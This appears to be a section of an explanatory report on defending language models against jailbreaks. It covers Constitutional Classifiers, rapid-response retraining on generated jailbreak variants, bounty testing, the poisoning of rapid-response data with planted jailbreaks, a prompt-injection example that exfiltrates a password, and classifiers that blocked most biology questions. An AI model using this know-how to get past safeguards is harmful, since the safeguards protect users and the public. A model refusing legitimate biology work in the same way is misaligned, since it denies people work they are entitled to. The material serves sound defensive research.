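Anthropic's *Next generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the final version adds about 1% to the cost of running Claude Opus 4, compared with 23.7% for the original system.

The gain in robustness is less certain, because the last figure is based on one breach in about 198,000 attempts. At the first version's rate, that many attempts would produce 3.7 breaches on average, but would produce one or none about 12% of the time by chance. The tests also differed in their questions, rewards and guarded models.

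Anthropic describes the 0.05% refusal rate as 87% lower than the original system's 0.38%. But it is only about a third lower than that of the rebuilt first version, which refused 0.073% of traffic. Most of the improvement therefore seems to have come from something other than the new design, such as different thresholds or rules.

Nobody found a universal jailbreak for the final version in about 1,736 hours of testing. The paid participants hadn't found one for the two-stage version either, but outside experts later did, using automated tools and a lot of effort. Failure to find a universal jailbreak in a bounty programme is therefore fairly weak evidence that none exists.

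### Blocking almost all of biology

Rules can also be very broad. When Anthropic launched its Claude Fable 5 model in 2026, the classifiers blocked almost every biology question because the company's tests indicated that the model could substantially help somebody make a biological weapon. According to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the company deliberately chose to block this broadly, which let people in other fields use the model sooner. Blocked biology questions go to a weaker model, Opus 5, so users usually still get an answer.

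*Claude's Benchmark Problems* reports that in outside tests, Fable 5's accuracy on GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, fell from 93.18% to 55.56% with the safeguards in place.

Over several weeks, Anthropic rewrote the rules to describe harmless uses in more detail, produced new training data and retrained the classifier. In its tests, this cut the number of biology questions sent to the weaker model by about 85%. Questions about symptoms, lab results and schoolwork now mostly get through, but questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design don't, so professional biologists still can't use the model for much of their work. Anthropic's help page, which also covers the later Fable 5.2, still says the work of reducing false positives is unfinished.

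Anthropic checked that the new classifier still generally catches harmful requests, but it gives no figure for the attacks that get past it. Outsiders therefore can't tell how much of the 85% came from better telling harmful requests from harmless ones, and how much from blocking less overall.

### Many variants of one jailbreak

Rapid response accepts that some attacks will succeed and tries to make each one work only briefly. Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024), in *Rapid Response*, tested five ways of doing this. The best one works like this:

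1. Somebody notices a jailbreak that has worked.
2. A language model summarises its strategy and writes similar prompts for other harmful requests, with 1,000 attempts for each strategy.
3. The defender fine-tunes a classifier on the observed jailbreaks, the variants and an equal number of benign prompts.
4. The defender resets the threshold so that the system refuses about as many benign prompts as before.

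Their benchmark covers six published jailbreak strategies and three guarded models (GPT-4o and two smaller open ones). The classifier was Llama Guard 2, an 8-billion-parameter model from Meta. For each strategy, they prepared one set of attacks for training, another of the same kind for testing, and a third that altered the strategy, as attackers might after an update. The three sets used different harmful requests.

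After the defender had seen one example of each strategy, the attack success rate fell by 99.6% on the same kinds of attack and by 93.6% on the altered ones. Refusals of benign WildChat prompts rose only slightly, probably in part because the classifier had trained on other WildChat prompts. With a few samples of each attack, the image detector SimCat was far less accurate, but it had not previously seen those attacks in any form.

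The classifier had trained on an earlier form of each altered jailbreak, so these attacks are unseen only in a weak sense. The benchmark doesn't test a seventh strategy unrelated to the other six. It also adds all six at once, so it can't show whether a classifier updated many times would forget older attacks, as the image classifiers in Dai and colleagues' experiment did.

The average attack success rate over both test sets fell from 12% without any variants to about 1.3% with the full 1,000 attempts per strategy. Peng and colleagues kept the training set the same size by repeating examples, so the improvement came from variety rather than longer training.

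The quality of the generator mattered less. The generators ranged from 8 billion to 405 billion weights, and going from the weakest to the strongest lowered the attack success rate by about 40%, though not steadily. Some variants didn't follow the original strategy at all. Another of the five methods, which has a model write text patterns to block, worked very well on the same kinds of attack but lost much more of its protection when the attacks changed.

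Anthropic later tried rapid response on about 16,000 prompts from the bounty programme that tested its prototype. It split them by date, generated variants of the earlier half, and trained a classifier on those. The success rate of the later half fell from 11% to 0.53%. Training took 30 to 40 minutes and checking took another hour or two, though deploying a new classifier could take days. The false-positive rate on difficult biology questions rose from 17.9% to 21.5%.

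This test is more realistic than the benchmark because people wrote the attacks over several weeks. But they wrote the later attacks against the old classifier, and many of the same people probably contributed to both halves. The test doesn't show how quickly they would have found new attacks if the updated classifier had started blocking them.

*AdaptiveGuard* (2025) argues that safeguard classifiers need to keep learning from new attacks after release. In its tests, a newer Llama Guard model caught 72% of 100 plainly worded harmful prompts but did much worse on 300 jailbreak versions of them.

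### What has to go right

A rule-based classifier protects only against harms that somebody thought to write down. Sharma and colleagues' chemical-weapons classifiers, for example, were not trained to catch a plan for a bank robbery. The classifiers Anthropic deployed with Claude Opus 4 in May 2025 initially covered only biological weapons, according to Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025). Rapid response doesn't need a list of harms in advance, but somebody still has to recognise a harmful answer when one appears.

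Both methods also need a generator that can write attacks and doesn't refuse to. A model with little knowledge of chemistry can't write a convincing answer about chemical weapons, and most commercial models refuse. Poor examples can also make a classifier worse. Sharma and colleagues trained the prototype partly on jailbreaks that a model had invented, but left these out of the training data for the later classifiers because the supposedly harmless examples that came with them were too close to the forbidden categories.

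Rapid response works only if someone notices the first successful attacks. Peng and colleagues assume that the defender can identify harmful answers after users have received them. Anthropic does this partly with slower, more accurate classifiers that check stored conversations. It also pays for reports of universal jailbreaks, with rewards of $1,500 to $26,000 in 2025, and hires firms to watch public forums and black markets. An attacker who keeps a jailbreak private and also gets past the slower classifiers could use it for a long time.

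Attackers may also plant altered jailbreaks for the defender to collect and train on, an attack studied in *Rapid Poison* (2026). The generator can then copy the alteration into many variants, so a few planted prompts may affect a large part of the training data.

Finally, the damage done before the update has to be tolerable. If a jailbreak produces 40 harmful answers a day, and the defender takes five days to notice it and two more to install a new classifier, it will produce 280 harmful answers before the update. Noticing the jailbreak two days earlier would prevent 80 of them, while cutting the training time from 40 minutes to ten would prevent almost none.

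For weapons, Anthropic assumes that an attacker would need dozens of answers over weeks or months, so a gap of a few days wouldn't be enough. It expects highly effective universal jailbreaks to be publicly available for at most one day in every five to ten, or 37 to 73 days a year. It accepts that its protection is weaker if an attacker needs only a little help. A prompt injection that makes a model send someone's password to a stranger, however, needs to succeed only once, so an update the next morning would be too late to protect that person.

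### Who has the attacks

Large providers can meet these requirements more easily because they see new attacks in their own traffic and can pay people to invent more. Anthropic paid $95,000 to participants in the prototype test and $55,000 in prizes for the public test. The next table compares the attack data different defenders can usually get.

| Needed for | Large provider | Small developer | Outside researcher |
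|---|---|---|---|
| Writing attacks | Its own models without refusal training | Open models | Open models |
| Finding new jailbreaks | Its own traffic, paid testers, hired investigators | A little traffic and published attacks | Published attacks |
| Setting thresholds | Its own traffic | A little traffic and public collections | Public collections |
| Training a probe | The main model's activations | Activations only if it runs the model itself | Activations of open models |

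Benign data are the easiest data for a small developer to get, but confirming a false-positive rate below 0.05% with 95% confidence takes at least 5,990 benign conversations, even if the classifier flags none of them. The WildChat dataset is large enough for this, but its conversations may be very different from those of a hospital's patients or a bank's customers.

A developer who rents a large provider's model also gets any classifiers the provider runs on it, but these cover only the harms the provider chose. A biological-weapons classifier won't stop customers from tricking a shop's chatbot into issuing refunds. The shop could write its own rules and generate training data from them, which is easier than for weapons because an ordinary model would probably generate most of the examples without refusing.

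Small developers depend mostly on what other people publish to learn about new jailbreaks. *GuardrailAgent* (2026) presents a defence that regularly searches for new papers on jailbreaks and stores descriptions of the attacks in them. Anyone could do this, but it covers only attacks that somebody has written up. The system also had more trouble recognising known jailbreaks after the researchers added other text to them. *A Framework for Rapidly Developing and Deploying Protection Against Large Language Model Attacks* (2025) describes a larger operation that gathers reports of new attacks, ranks them by urgency and turns them into detection rules. A small developer would find it much easier to subscribe to such a service than to build one.

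Outside researchers can repeat much of this work but can't easily check the systems in use. Peng and colleagues released their benchmark, and Sharma and colleagues published their chemical-weapons rules but withheld some details of the method for security. The US and UK governments' AI testing bodies had much better access. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* describes how both bodies tested several versions of the classifiers before release.

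Providers have good reason not to publish the jailbreaks they collect, since attackers could use them too. Rules are safer to share because a list of forbidden subjects contains no working attack. A small developer with the rules and a capable open model could generate its own training data, though it would still have to learn about new kinds of jailbreak some other way.
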